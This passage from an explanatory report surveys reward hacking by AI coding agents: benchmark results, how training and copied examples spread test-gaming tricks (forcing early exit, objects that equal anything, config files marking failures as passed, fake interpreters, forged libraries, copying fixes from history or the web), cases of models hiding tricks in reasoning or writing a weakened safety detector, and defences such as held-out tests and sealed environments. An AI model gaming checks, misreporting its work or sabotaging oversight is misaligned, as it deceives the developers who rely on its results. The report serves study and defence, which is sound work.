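| Claude Opus | 11% (version 5.5) | 0% | 4.1% (version 5.5) |
| Claude Fable | 46% (version 5.1) | 10% | 4.1% (version 5.2) |
| GPT Astra | 47% (GPT-6) | 0% | 0.8% (GPT-6.2) |
| Gemini Flash | 75% (version 3.8) | 5% | 62.8% (version 3.8) |
| Grok | 78% (version 4.7) | 15% | 50.9% (version 4.7) |

Newer versions may explain part of the drop for Fable and Astra, but probably not all of it. Gray Swan's announcement also lists GPT-6 Astra, the version that Phan and colleagues tested, among the models that scored between 0.7% and 9.5%.

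Planted clues account for some of the gap, because they give the agent a shortcut that many ordinary tasks lack. An agent has to explore to find the clue, so skill at exploring raises the measured rate. Phan and colleagues compared older and newer models on matched tasks and found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came across fewer clues than later models and used fewer of those they found. In *BaitBench*, another benchmark with planted shortcuts, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) judged 57.1% of runs by seven leading agents to be reward hacking. The tasks were small machine-learning problems with known flaws, and the agents often submitted results that they had recognised as invalid.

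The software engineering tasks in CheatBench had no planted clue, which may be one reason for the low scores there. Another possible reason is that developers have trained models not to search a repository's history for the fix, a shortcut that became notorious in 2025. Gui concludes that recent Claude models no longer do it. GPT-6 Sol scored 0% in software engineering and 100% in four other categories, which suggests that a model can avoid a shortcut its developer knows about and still take others.

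Instructions also affect how often models cheat. Phan and colleagues usually left the ban on shortcuts implicit, as an employer would. Adding "Don't cheat!" or a reminder to submit one's own work often lowered the rate considerably, but Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more with the reminder. One chess task originally asked agents to beat the best chess algorithms. When the researchers asked them instead to show their ability against other players, cheating fell sharply, perhaps because the old wording made using a chess engine seem reasonable. Mantas Mazeika, one of the researchers, told IT Brew for *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* that simple instructions such as "Do your own work" sometimes manage the problem, because developers have made models follow instructions very literally. But in Prasad and colleagues' tests, a prompt that drew attention to validity lowered the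 rate by only 6.2 percentage points. The instructions that worked best in *ImpossibleBench* told the model to stop and explain instead.

Task difficulty probably affects gaming in two opposing ways. A harder task takes more work to solve honestly, which favours the shortcut, but it can also make the shortcut harder, since an agent may have to understand a large codebase before it can fool the tests. This would explain why Thaman and Gui found more gaming on harder tasks, while *ImpossibleBench* found that models were more likely to game the impossible version of a problem if the original was easy. The impossible versions have no honest solution at any level of difficulty, so only the difficulty of the shortcut varies. Thaman similarly concludes that models game when the exploit is simpler than the honest solution.

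Finally, researchers disagree about what counts as cheating. Phan and colleagues include failed attempts, whereas *ImpossibleBench* counts only those that pass the tests. Phan and colleagues also object that openly contradictory tests can lead an agent to repair the test and report the change, which is arguably helpful. Gui allows an agent to run `git log --all`, which lists a project's history on every branch, and to try to recall the published code from memory, but Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues count both as cheating in *Shortcutting the Fix* (2026). AISI counts any action that is out of scope or explicitly prohibited. By that standard, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs on cybersecurity tasks and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). AISI thinks the models may sometimes have misunderstood what was allowed.

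A model's measured cheating rate can depend heavily on the test setup. Claude Opus 4.8 almost never cheated in Gui's tests, where the fix was not available to it. On SWE-bench Pro, where the fix was available, the coding-tool maker Cursor found that 63% of the model's successful fixes came from retrieving the answer. The harness also matters. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 42% of cases in its developer's own harness and in 97% in a general-purpose one. Developers who want to know the rate for their own loop have to measure it there, with the same harness and instructions.

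### How training produces the habit

Coding models learn partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, usually by running tests, and training makes whatever led to a high score more likely. This is how the accidental exploits in IBM Research's experiments became habits. An impossible task, where the tests reject correct code, is worse than a weak check because only gaming earns a reward. Flawed tests of this kind are common even in carefully built benchmarks, as OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found.

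DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero share an architecture and the same initial training, but V3 then learned mainly from example answers, while R1-Zero learned by reinforcement learning. Thaman measured gaming rates of 0.6% for V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, with a similar gap on all four kinds of job. This is strong but not conclusive evidence that reinforcement learning increases gaming, because the models' later training also differed in other ways. Reinforcement learning does not always leave a high rate, since the Claude 4.5 models were also trained partly with it and had a gaming rate of 0% on the standard tasks.

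Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, taught models to game tests. They had four small models with publicly available weights read invented documents describing how a common Python testing tool works and how a program can fool it. The tricks include ending the test run early with a success signal, returning an object that equals anything, and adding a settings file that reports failed tests as passed. The models then practised on 1,461 programming problems, where the only reward for correctness came from this testing tool.

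The researchers tested the submissions with a stricter evaluator that called each function directly and checked its answers. They counted a submission as gaming only if it contained one of the known tricks, passed the weak check and failed the strict one. All four models learned to game. The share of submissions that passed the weak check rose above the share that passed the strict one, and the known tricks accounted for most of the gap. In a separate experiment, the prompt described the tricks and forbade them, which delayed and reduced the gaming but did not stop it. The models' written reasoning hid or disguised the trick in about 30% of cases for two of the models and in nearly all cases for the other two.

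Some coding models learn to game tests more readily than others. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that researchers built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit and had more trouble than expected getting models to learn the exploits. Qwen models learned to game the problems very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models applied exploits learned on one problem to others much more readily. A developer therefore can't infer from one model family how much risk a weak check poses with another.

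There is also evidence that gaming spreads beyond the tasks on which a model learned it. The post *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that, after a model was trained on examples of gaming that did little harm, its rate of successful gaming on tasks where this would do serious harm rose from 28% to 78%. All the tasks were artificial and had a similar structure, so the figure probably overstates the spread to real work. Phan and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment at Anthropic by Richard Qi and others in which agents trained in deliberately vulnerable environments later attacked outside systems in simulated tests to raise their reward. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, to which reward gaming contributed, shows that such behaviour can extend beyond the test environment.

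In an earlier Anthropic experiment, researchers gave a model hints about how to manipulate its rewards and then trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat and also began to deceive, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study itself, it produced a weakened detector. Further training on human feedback made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved in programming tasks. Good behavior in chat is therefore poor evidence of how a model will behave when it writes code in a loop.

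When the same researchers told the model during training that gaming was allowed, misalignment fell sharply, while strict warnings against gaming raised it. They argue that a model with permission to game does not learn to associate gaming with breaking rules in general. This is consistent with the finding that strict prompts reduce gaming in *ImpossibleBench*, because those prompts guided an already trained model and did not change what it had learned.

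Developers also run into these problems in their own training. Phan and colleagues report that Anthropic undid part of a training run after agents learned to write messages to reviewers their instructions never mentioned. The agents had also learned to earn a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers.

### How gaming passes from one agent to another

A model can also pick up a trick from code it reads, without further training. Hu and colleagues used two of their trained models as teammates for 14 other models that had not received this training. Each of the 14 read 3, 5 or 10 of a teammate's passing submissions to other problems, then wrote its own solution. When the examples mostly relied on the settings-file trick, Claude Opus 4.7 gamed the tests in 51.5% of its submissions after reading three examples and in 84.9% after reading ten. Gemini 3.1 Pro gamed them in 69% to 77% of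 its submissions, while GPT-5.5 stayed below 1%.

The early-exit trick spread much less than the settings-file trick. The researchers suggest that this is because a settings file looks like a normal part of a test setup, whereas a command to quit has no obvious use in a solution. GPT-5.5 rarely copied the settings-file trick on its first attempt, but when that attempt failed and it could revise its solution, it gamed the tests in 14.5% of cases after three examples and 24.9% after ten.

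The researchers then removed the original teammate and let each new agent learn from the previous one's passing code. They calculated that the trick spreads if R = *kθ*/*u* is greater than 1 and fades if it is less. Here *k* is the number of passing submissions each agent reads, θ is the probability that it copies a single bad example, and *u* is the probability that it passes honestly when it sees none. If a small share *x* of the passing submissions contains the trick, the chance that an agent sees one bad example is about *kx*. About *kxθ* of its submissions are therefore gamed passes and about *u* are honest ones, so the share at the next step is about *x* × *kθ*/*u*.

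For example, with five examples and a 10% chance of copying, R is 0.5/0.8 = 0.63 when agents solve 80% of problems honestly. If they solve only 40%, R is 1.25. The trick can spread on hard problems because there are fewer honest solutions to copy instead. The formula assumes that agents choose examples at random and that a model's habits stay fixed. The second assumption was too optimistic for the actual chains. As Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the early-exit trick along on hard problems, the comments justifying it became more frequent and more persuasive. When another model, Qwen3-235B, failed its first attempt, it then gamed the tests in at most 16% of cases with examples from the original teammate, but in 65% to 83% with examples from the sixth agent in the chain.

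An improvement loop has much the same structure if its proposer reads earlier accepted changes, or if it builds new programs from a pool of high scorers, as AlphaEvolve does. A change that raised the score without improving the code can then serve as an example for later rounds as well as a faulty base for them. The risk is greatest late in a run, when the easy gains are gone and few genuine improvements pass. A loop can reduce the risk by showing the proposer fewer past solutions, or by first checking them with a stricter evaluator than the gate uses.

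## What do held-out tests and sealed environments catch?

Held-out tests, which the proposer never sees, catch code that works only on the visible tests. A sealed environment keeps the proposer from reaching the scoring code or copying existing answers. Held-out tests can't catch a copied answer that is correct, so they don't remove the need for sealing. Sealing doesn't remove the need for held-out tests either, since the proposer can still write code that fits only the visible tests.

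### Two test suites for one program

SpecBench, the set of system-building tasks introduced earlier, measures how far a visible test score overstates the quality of a program. Zhao and colleagues published it in May 2026 with 30 tasks, including a spreadsheet, a regular-expression engine and a C compiler. The agent can run a visible suite, with 59 tests on average, that checks one feature at a time. When the agent has finished, the researchers run a held-out suite, with 93 tests on average, that combines the same features as a user would. For a program *c*, they define the gap as

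Δ(*c*) = visible pass rate of *c* − held-out pass rate of *c*.

One task is a SQL database, a program that stores tables and answers queries about them. Suppose it holds a table of employees, with a name and a department number, and a table of departments, with a number and a city. The two suites would then contain queries of these kinds:

```sql
-- visible: one feature at a time
SELECT name FROM employees;
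SELECT dept, COUNT(*) FROM employees GROUP BY dept;
SELECT * FROM employees JOIN departments ON dept = id;

-- held out: the features together
SELECT city, COUNT(*)
FROM employees JOIN departments ON dept = id
GROUP BY city HAVING COUNT(*) > 1;
```

The last query counts the employees in each city and keeps the cities that have more than one. JOIN matches employees to departments, GROUP BY collects the matched rows by city, and HAVING drops the groups with only one employee. Agents often wrote a separate routine for each keyword, which is enough to pass the visible tests. But `city` comes from the departments table, so the query fails if the GROUP BY routine reads only the employees table. One such database passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the held-out ones, a gap of 65 percentage points.

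The gap grows with system size, which Zhao and colleagues measured by the length of a reference solution that passes both suites. The gap's 90th percentile rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in code. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. Size predicts the gap only roughly (R² = 0.21), because some small systems have features that interact in difficult ways and some large ones divide neatly into parts.

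The researchers attribute the growing gap to interactions multiplying faster than features. Ten features form 45 pairs and 50 features form 1,225, so tests of single features cover a shrinking share of what can go wrong. The benchmark's design probably adds to the effect, because the largest systems have about nine times as much code as the smallest but visible test suites of about the same size (54 tests on average, against 53). The gap might grow more slowly in a project whose test suite grows with its code.

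Zhao and colleagues also varied the search strategy used with the coding agent. They tested a simple chain of revisions, the autoresearch rule of keeping the best version so far, and AIDE, which grows a tree of versions and extends the one with the highest score. With Anthropic's Claude Code, the gap was between 43 and 48 points under all three strategies. With OpenAI's Codex, AIDE gave the best held-out score and autoresearch the largest gap. With the open-source agent OpenCode, AIDE gave the largest gap. These results give developers little reason to expect a different search rule to solve the problem.

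Longer search didn't close the gap either. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout the runs, and for Codex and Claude Code it rose in the later steps. The worst gaps often widened too. Autoresearch had a flatter curve than the other strategies, but its gap never closed.

The lookup-table "compiler" mentioned earlier came out of one of these searches. Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its program computes a fingerprint of a source file's text, looks up the matching output and generates code that prints it. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the run, the agent had written a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. AIDE ranked versions by their visible score, so it chose the lookup table, as a greedy gate would have.

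### Bugs, weak ability or gaming?

Zhao and colleagues call Δ the "reward hacking gap". Ordinary bugs also widen it, and so does a model's inability to design a large system. The lookup table is clearly gaming, but the SQL database could be poor engineering.

The researchers argue that the gap between the visible and held-out suites is gaming because the held-out tests add no new requirements. The specification requires every combination of features that they check and states that users will combine features. The reference solution passes both suites, so a single program can do it. A program that met the specification would therefore have no gap, and one that passes only the visible suite scores higher on the proxy than its true compliance justifies. Reward hacking in this sense is a divergence between a proxy and a goal, and it requires no intent.

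This argument shows that the program falls short of the specification, but not why. Some of the researchers' results suggest that the cause is limited ability. Weaker models had larger gaps, although they passed about as many visible tests as stronger ones. When the researchers read the generated programs, they found that deliberate exploits were rare. Features that failed to work together were much more common, and the researchers state that these failures were not deliberate.

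They also added tests of combined features to the visible suite, which helps to separate the two explanations. If agents had neglected the combinations only because nothing rewarded them, the gap should have shrunk. It shrank from 35 points to 9 on the SQL database, but it grew by 25 points on the C compiler and hardly moved on several other tasks, probably because the agents found the combinations too hard.

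A C compiler that nobody had optimised for SpecBench also had a gap on it, of 14.5 points. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 186,000-line program under continuous human supervision, and the compiler passes the whole GCC torture suite of more than 900 test programs. Nearly all of the gap came from invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected, such as one that passes three arguments to a function with two parameters. The torture suite checks only that correct programs run correctly.

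| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup-table compiler | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| SQL database with separate routines | 100% | 35% | 65 |
| Supervised C compiler | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 |
| Real compiler that AIDE passed over | 53% | 43% | 10 |

The table also shows why a gate shouldn't select for a small gap. The compiler that AIDE passed over has the smallest gap of the four but passes only about half as many held-out tests as the supervised one, and a program that fails every test has a gap of zero. The held-out score is the better basis for choosing between candidates. A large gap is still a warning that the visible tests are weak, whatever the proposer intended.

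### Why held-out tests did less in EvilGenie

In EvilGenie (November 2025), held-out tests added little beyond a model judge. Gabor and colleagues used 154 hard programming-contest problems, each requiring one short program. They held out a random 30% of the tests for each problem, up to ten, and showed the agent the rest.

Three commercial coding agents submitted 14 programs that passed the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test. Seven of these were reward hacking. Three were heuristic solutions, which use a shortcut that works on many inputs but isn't valid in general. The other four were legitimate attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case, so more than a quarter of the 14 were false alarms. The held-out tests also missed some bad programs. Claude Code sometimes wrote programs that solved small inputs correctly and printed 0 for every large one, and three of its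 heuristic solutions passed all the tests, visible and held-out.

The judge, GPT-5, read the problem and the submitted program. On problems with clear specifications, it missed no known case of reward hacking and raised one false alarm. This is encouraging but thin evidence, because the researchers compared judges on 308 submissions that contained only 12 cases of reward hacking, and the reported rates imply that about four of those were on clearly specified problems.

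The kind of task explains much of the disagreement with SpecBench. A contest solution fits on a page or two, where a reader can easily spot a hard-coded answer. In a 30,000-line database program, each routine may look sensible, and the fault is in what the routines fail to share. Gabor and colleagues expect judges to find large codebases harder, and the monitors in *ImpossibleBench* did much worse on repository tasks than on contest problems.

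The two benchmarks also chose their held-out tests differently. EvilGenie used a random sample of the original tests, which would miss the same kinds of faults as the visible ones, while SpecBench used tests that checked what the visible suite left out. The two-pass sorting function from earlier correctly sorts every list of up to three items, so no number of held-out tests with three items would expose it. Of the 24 possible orders of four different numbers, it fails on the 6 that put the smallest number last. Ten held-out tests with random orders of four numbers would miss the fault with a probability of 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. Longer lists would expose it in fewer tests.

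Gabor and colleagues still see a use for held-out tests as a first filter, because the tests take little compute and text hidden in the code can't sway them as it might sway a model judge. Among clearly specified problems, the researchers found none where a hard-coded solution passed every held-out test. A model judge is most useful for deciding whether the author of a short program took a shortcut on purpose. Tests that combine features are more likely to show whether a large system works.

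### Sealing the environment

In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (2026), Jain describes an audit in which Cursor found that Claude Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved 63% of its successful fixes on SWE-bench Pro. An auditing agent read 731 runs without knowing which had passed. In 57% of the runs, the model had found the accepted fix or the corrected file on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it had found the fix in the repository's history.

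Cursor then repeated the benchmark in a stricter harness, which replaces the repository's history with a single commit before the agent starts and restores the original history only for scoring. The harness also blocks network access, except to a list of package registries from which programs download the libraries they need. Opus 4.8 Max's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

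If 63% of the successes were copies, they contributed about 55 of the 87 points, yet sealing the environment lowered the score by only 14. Unless sealing changed something else, the model solved about three quarters of those bugs without looking up the answer. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar proportion. A frontier model had copied solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved, and it still solved 237 of them after the researchers blocked GitHub. So a model that copies a fix can often fix the bug itself or remember the fix from training, and an audit that counts copies will overstate how much of the score is undeserved.

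Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, isolated one of the two routes. They kept the internet off throughout and removed only the commits made after the point at which the agent starts work. The effect varied greatly between models:

| Model | Source | What the researchers removed | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5 | Jain | History and most network access | 74.7% | 54.0% |
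| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | Jain | History and most network access | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder Next | Gupta and colleagues | Later history only | 57.8% | 43.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Gupta and colleagues | Later history only | 57.5% | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | Gupta and colleagues | Later history only | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gupta and colleagues | Later history only | 54.0% | 54.5% |

For Opus 4.6, Jain reports a drop of under one point from sealing both routes, while Gupta and colleagues measured a drop of almost seven points from sealing history alone. The studies used different harnesses and prompts, which can change the result a great deal. When Gupta and colleagues told Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B to inspect the project's history before editing, it scored 66.8%, compared with 49.7% in the sealed version without that instruction. Jain also observed more attempts to cheat when the prompt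 told the model to work without stopping.

A repository can leak the fix even after its maintainers believe they have cleaned it. The image-building code behind *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) had removed later commits from Python projects but not from projects in other languages, so agents could use the pull request number in the task description to find the fix. Removing the leftover history lowered Claude Opus 4.7's score by 8 points, and none of the eight models tested scored higher. The leak also affects training, because a model that finds the fix earns the reward. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) reports finding the leak in official SWE-bench images and having to clean the images used for training.

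Blocking one exploit often leaves another available. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) repaired a task by removing the answer from its history, and the original exploit failed when they replayed it. But a fresh agent found a readable copy of a withheld test elsewhere in the environment. Replaying a known exploit is therefore a weak check on whether an environment is sealed. The researchers recommend having capable agents make new attempts, then auditing every pass.

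*SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, which Zheng and colleagues published in September 2026, combines sealing with repairs to the tasks. According to Dan and colleagues, it blocks sites that host code, hides test files and revises 102 tasks that outside audits and user reports had found faulty. With the leaks closed, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 failures became passes, an imbalance far too large for ordinary variation between runs. Dan and colleagues, who developed a competing repair of the same benchmark, criticise the use of a block list. Their own harness lets the agent contact only the server that runs the model. This is safer in principle, because a block list fails on any site its maintainers forgot. Cursor's audit found an agent that had obtained the solution and the held-out tests from a mirror of SWE-bench.

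A sealed environment also has to protect the scoring from the agent. In the original SWE-Bench Pro, the tests ran in the same environment as the agent. Dan and colleagues showed that a script could get full marks without editing any source code by replacing the Python interpreter with a program that prints "PASSED". They now save the agent's changes as a patch, apply it to a clean copy of the environment and run the tests there. This exposed several cases in which Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and a model called Inkling could not download a library their code needed and fabricated one outside the patch. The code passed the tests in the agent's environment but failed in the clean one. A fake library inside the patch would be copied into the clean environment, so the researchers also search patches and transcripts for signs of forgery.

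Good protection can hold up for a long time. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software tasks, audited 20 tasks and found that agents attempted exploits on 15 of them. The attempts used 5% to 45% as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as honest work on the same task, but none earned a reward.

### What sealing costs

Sealing an environment removes useful information along with the answers. One agent in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) had to repair a bug that a recent change had introduced, and it began by searching the project's history for the bug's number. Any competent developer would have made the same search, but it turned up the official fix. Bug reports also link to web pages and screenshots that explain the problem. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) accepts the loss of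 this context because it considers leaks the more serious risk.

Their way of sealing project history can cause false rejections. Where they couldn't disable the commands `git log` and `git show`, they failed any otherwise successful run that used either one. An agent that looked up when a line had last changed, then wrote its own fix, would therefore fail. Deleting later commits before the run avoids the problem, because the agent can still read the earlier history. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar approach. The developers patched the leaking images, ran a judge over the finished transcripts and reviewed its findings by hand.

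Some tasks also become much harder. When Luo and colleagues blocked the network for a task on reconstructing a robot model, only one of the fresh attempts succeeded honestly. The task may really be that hard, but a loop that rarely produces a success has little to select from. *ImpossibleBench* found the same trade-off with hidden tests, which almost ended gaming but also lowered honest success.

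Whether sealing is worth its drawbacks depends on what the score is for. Jain argues that broad access is legitimate when an evaluation measures how well an agent uses the context of a real codebase, and that the choice of what to measure should determine the harness. For the reasons given earlier, a loop that rewrites its own agent harness needs sealing more than one that repairs an application.

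Held-out tests have a drawback, because a proposer can't question a requirement it can't see. The earlier estimate of broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro comes from OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026). Dan and colleagues went through all 731 tasks and repaired or discarded 480. In 141 of them, the main fault was that the tests required something the instructions didn't mention. In one task, the instructions were to list installed Mac applications. Two agents followed them and reported "Sample.app", but the test accepted only "Sample". In another 34, the tests were too weak. The tests for one of these would have accepted a cache whose function for storing data did nothing.

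The review took 23 engineers 404 hours. For each revised instruction, a second engineer who had not seen the original task or its solution wrote a program from the new text, and the researchers kept the revision only if that program passed the held-out tests. A team running its own loop can use the same check on a small scale. If a competent colleague using only the specification can't write a program that passes the held-out tests, those tests will probably reject good candidates too.

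### How a held-out set wears out

A held-out set gives independent evidence only as long as its results don't influence the code. In a loop, each of the gate's decisions reveals a little about the held-out tests. Suppose the gate for the sorting function uses held-out lists of up to four items and rejects the version that makes two passes over the list. The proposer then tries three passes, which is enough to sort any four items, and the gate accepts. The proposer has never seen a held-out test, but the code now fits those tests as the earlier version fitted the visible ones. It still turns 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 into 2, 1, 3, 4, 5.

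Students in the program-repair experiment saw only how many tests their programs had passed, but the programs still overfitted. Reporting only "accepted" or "rejected" reveals less about the held-out tests than a score does, but it still reveals something, and every further comparison gives a candidate another chance to win by luck. AIDE² judged 99 proposals on data that its agents never saw, so that data had become part of the selection by the end of the run. The separate test on GPU kernels was better evidence that reward hacking had fallen, because it played no part in accepting changes.

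Public test sets also become less reliable as models train on them. In February 2026, 18 months after OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, the company's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) described the benchmark as increasingly contaminated and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. By October, the best systems were solving about 99% of the repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro, even with the network locked. Some of that is surely real ability, but the fixes were public before the models were trained, and sealing the test environment can't remove what a model has already memorised.

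Private code offers better protection, which is one reason Cursor prefers evaluations built from private repositories. A developer can go further by keeping separate tests for the gate and for occasional audits, and by writing new audit tests from bugs that users report after the loop has made its changes. Once someone has revised the code or the proposer's instructions because of an audit result, the tests from that audit belong with the gate's, and the next audit needs new ones.

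## Does passing the tests mean that a change is good?

Even an honest proposer in a sealed environment can write a change that passes every test but that the project's developers would reject. A correct change can also fail when a test requires something that nobody asked for. Researchers have measured both errors on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, where the tests come from the change that originally fixed each problem.

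### What maintainers would merge

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026) compared the benchmark's results with the judgments of maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project. Two maintainers from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation tool) and one from pytest (a testing tool) reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. Five models wrote them, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5.

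The maintainers worked in GitHub, as they normally would, and METR did not tell them who had written each patch. They either accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason. METR counted a patch that failed the benchmark's tests as one that maintainers would reject.

After an adjustment for the reviewers' inconsistency, the merge rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test pass rate. The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the difference between them may be due to the reviewers as much as the projects.

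METR sorted the rejections by their main reason:

| Reason | Meaning | Could a better test catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality | The change does not fix the issue, or has bugs | Yes |
| Breaks other code | The change fixes the issue but damages something else | Yes |
| Code quality | The code is verbose or ignores the project's standards | Mostly not |

A few rejections had no recorded reason. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, METR called the functional failures "a meaningful chunk" of the total. These patches were hollow improvements because they passed the tests without fixing the bug. The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but also had more functional failures among its passing patches, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved on code quality. GPT-5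 was much weaker than the Anthropic models on code quality.

METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of producing mergeable work. Each model had one attempt and, unlike a human contributor, no chance to respond to a reviewer. Better prompts might have fixed many of the quality problems. The maintainers also had no continuous integration, the automated checks that normally run on every pull request, and the issues were old. However, METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the size of the gap describes agents of 2024 and 2025.

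The single attempt matters less for gates, because a gate in an improvement loop evaluates the candidate as submitted, with no conversation. METR's study shows how often a test suite used as a gate would accept changes that the maintainers would reject. Cognition's FrontierCode benchmark, a later response to the problem, grades changes on whether a maintainer would merge them.

The gap may be wider for large changes. The human fixes in this sample changed about 17 lines on average. METR's *Research Update* (2025) was a smaller study of changes that averaged over 500 lines. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of tasks in that study, but none of the patches METR's staff reviewed was fit to merge as written.

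### How consistent are the maintainers?

METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that their projects had merged years before, and the maintainers accepted 68% of them. If the other 32% were good changes, maintainers have a high false rejection rate, and some of the gap between test results and maintainers' decisions is reviewer noise.

METR adjusts for this by dividing every merge rate by 0.68. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. The test pass rate needs no adjustment because all the human patches pass the tests. The average gap between the test pass rate and the merge rate is 34.9 points before the adjustment and 24.2 points after it. The adjustment changes only the merge rate *m*, so *m*/0.68 − *m* = 34.9 − 24.2 = 10.7 points. That gives an average merge rate of about 23% before the adjustment and an average test pass rate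 of about 58%.

| | Share of all attempts | Share of patches that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 58% | 100% |
| Merged, raw | 23% | 39% |
| Merged, adjusted | 33% | 58% |

The raw figures suggest that about six in ten passing patches were not good enough. After the adjustment, the share falls to about four in ten, which METR's summary describes as roughly half.

The 68% baseline is uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. A 95% interval for it runs from about 54% to 80%, and the adjusted gap would be about 16 points at the low end and 29 at the high end. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. The gap remains throughout that range, but its size is less certain than the figure of 24.2 points suggests.

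Dividing by 0.68 also assumes that maintainers never accept a bad patch. Suppose they accept good patches 68% of the time and bad ones with probability *f*. If a share *g* of the passing patches is good, they merge 0.68*g* + *f*(1 − *g*) of them. With 39% merged, *g* is 58% when *f* is zero and 51% when *f* is 10%. METR's adjustment therefore overstates the share of good patches if maintainers let bad ones through, and some do. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 performance fixes by coding agents that maintainers had merged, and 9 of them gave no significant speedup or made the program slower. In *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026), maintainers had merged 73.5% of the changes, many of which introduced new warnings from automated code checkers.

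Prejudice against AI code would lower its acceptance rate. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed reviewers on their willingness to accept changes that had passed automated checks. For refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does, 146 respondents were less willing when AI had written the change and 21 were more willing. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) found that when maintainers identified pull requests as AI slop, they closed most without comment and a few merely because the code looked AI-written. METR hid the source of the code to avoid this bias, though it concedes that maintainers could sometimes have guessed it from the style. They might also have recognised the human patches, which would have inflated the baseline.

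The maintainers seem to have been inconsistent mostly about finishing touches. They rated 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, but accepted only 68%. METR repeated the comparison with "at least 80% of the way" as the pass mark, and the adjusted scores were still only about half the test scores, so disagreement over details does not explain the gap.

Reviewers also disagree about whether a patch is correct. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 35 professional developers judged 189 machine-written patches, with five judgments for each. All five agreed on 118 patches, or 62%. The reviewers had not worked on the projects, which probably made agreement harder.

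Noise of this size also limits what the study can show about progress. METR found that merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but calls this weak evidence. Among models that were the best of their time, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12. *Are LLMs not getting better?* reanalysed the merge rates and found that a flat line predicted them better than a rising one, but five models are too few to settle the question.

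### Changes that no test examines

Unlike SWE-bench problems, ordinary commits (recorded changes to a project) often come without a test that fails before the fix and passes after it. Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, tested three models on 212 commits from eight open-source C projects, 187 of them bug fixes and 25 small new features. For each commit, the model received the file, the function name and the original commit message, and had one attempt. The researchers ran the project's test suite on the result where they could. Two doctoral students then independently inspected all 212 changes from each model, comparing them with the human version and tracing inputs that triggered the bug.

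| Model | Passed the test suite, of changes tested | Judged correct, of all 212 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 124 of 143 (87%) | 69 (33%) |
| Qwen3-Coder | 77 of 98 (79%) | 48 (23%) |
| Ministral 3 | 84 of 117 (72%) | 34 (16%) |

The columns have different denominators because one project had no tests and some changes didn't compile, so comparing results within a single project is fairer. The researchers ran FFmpeg's test suite on 56 of GPT-4o's 75 changes to that project, and all 56 passed. The inspectors judged only 10 of the 75 correct, so at least 46 of the 56 were wrong.

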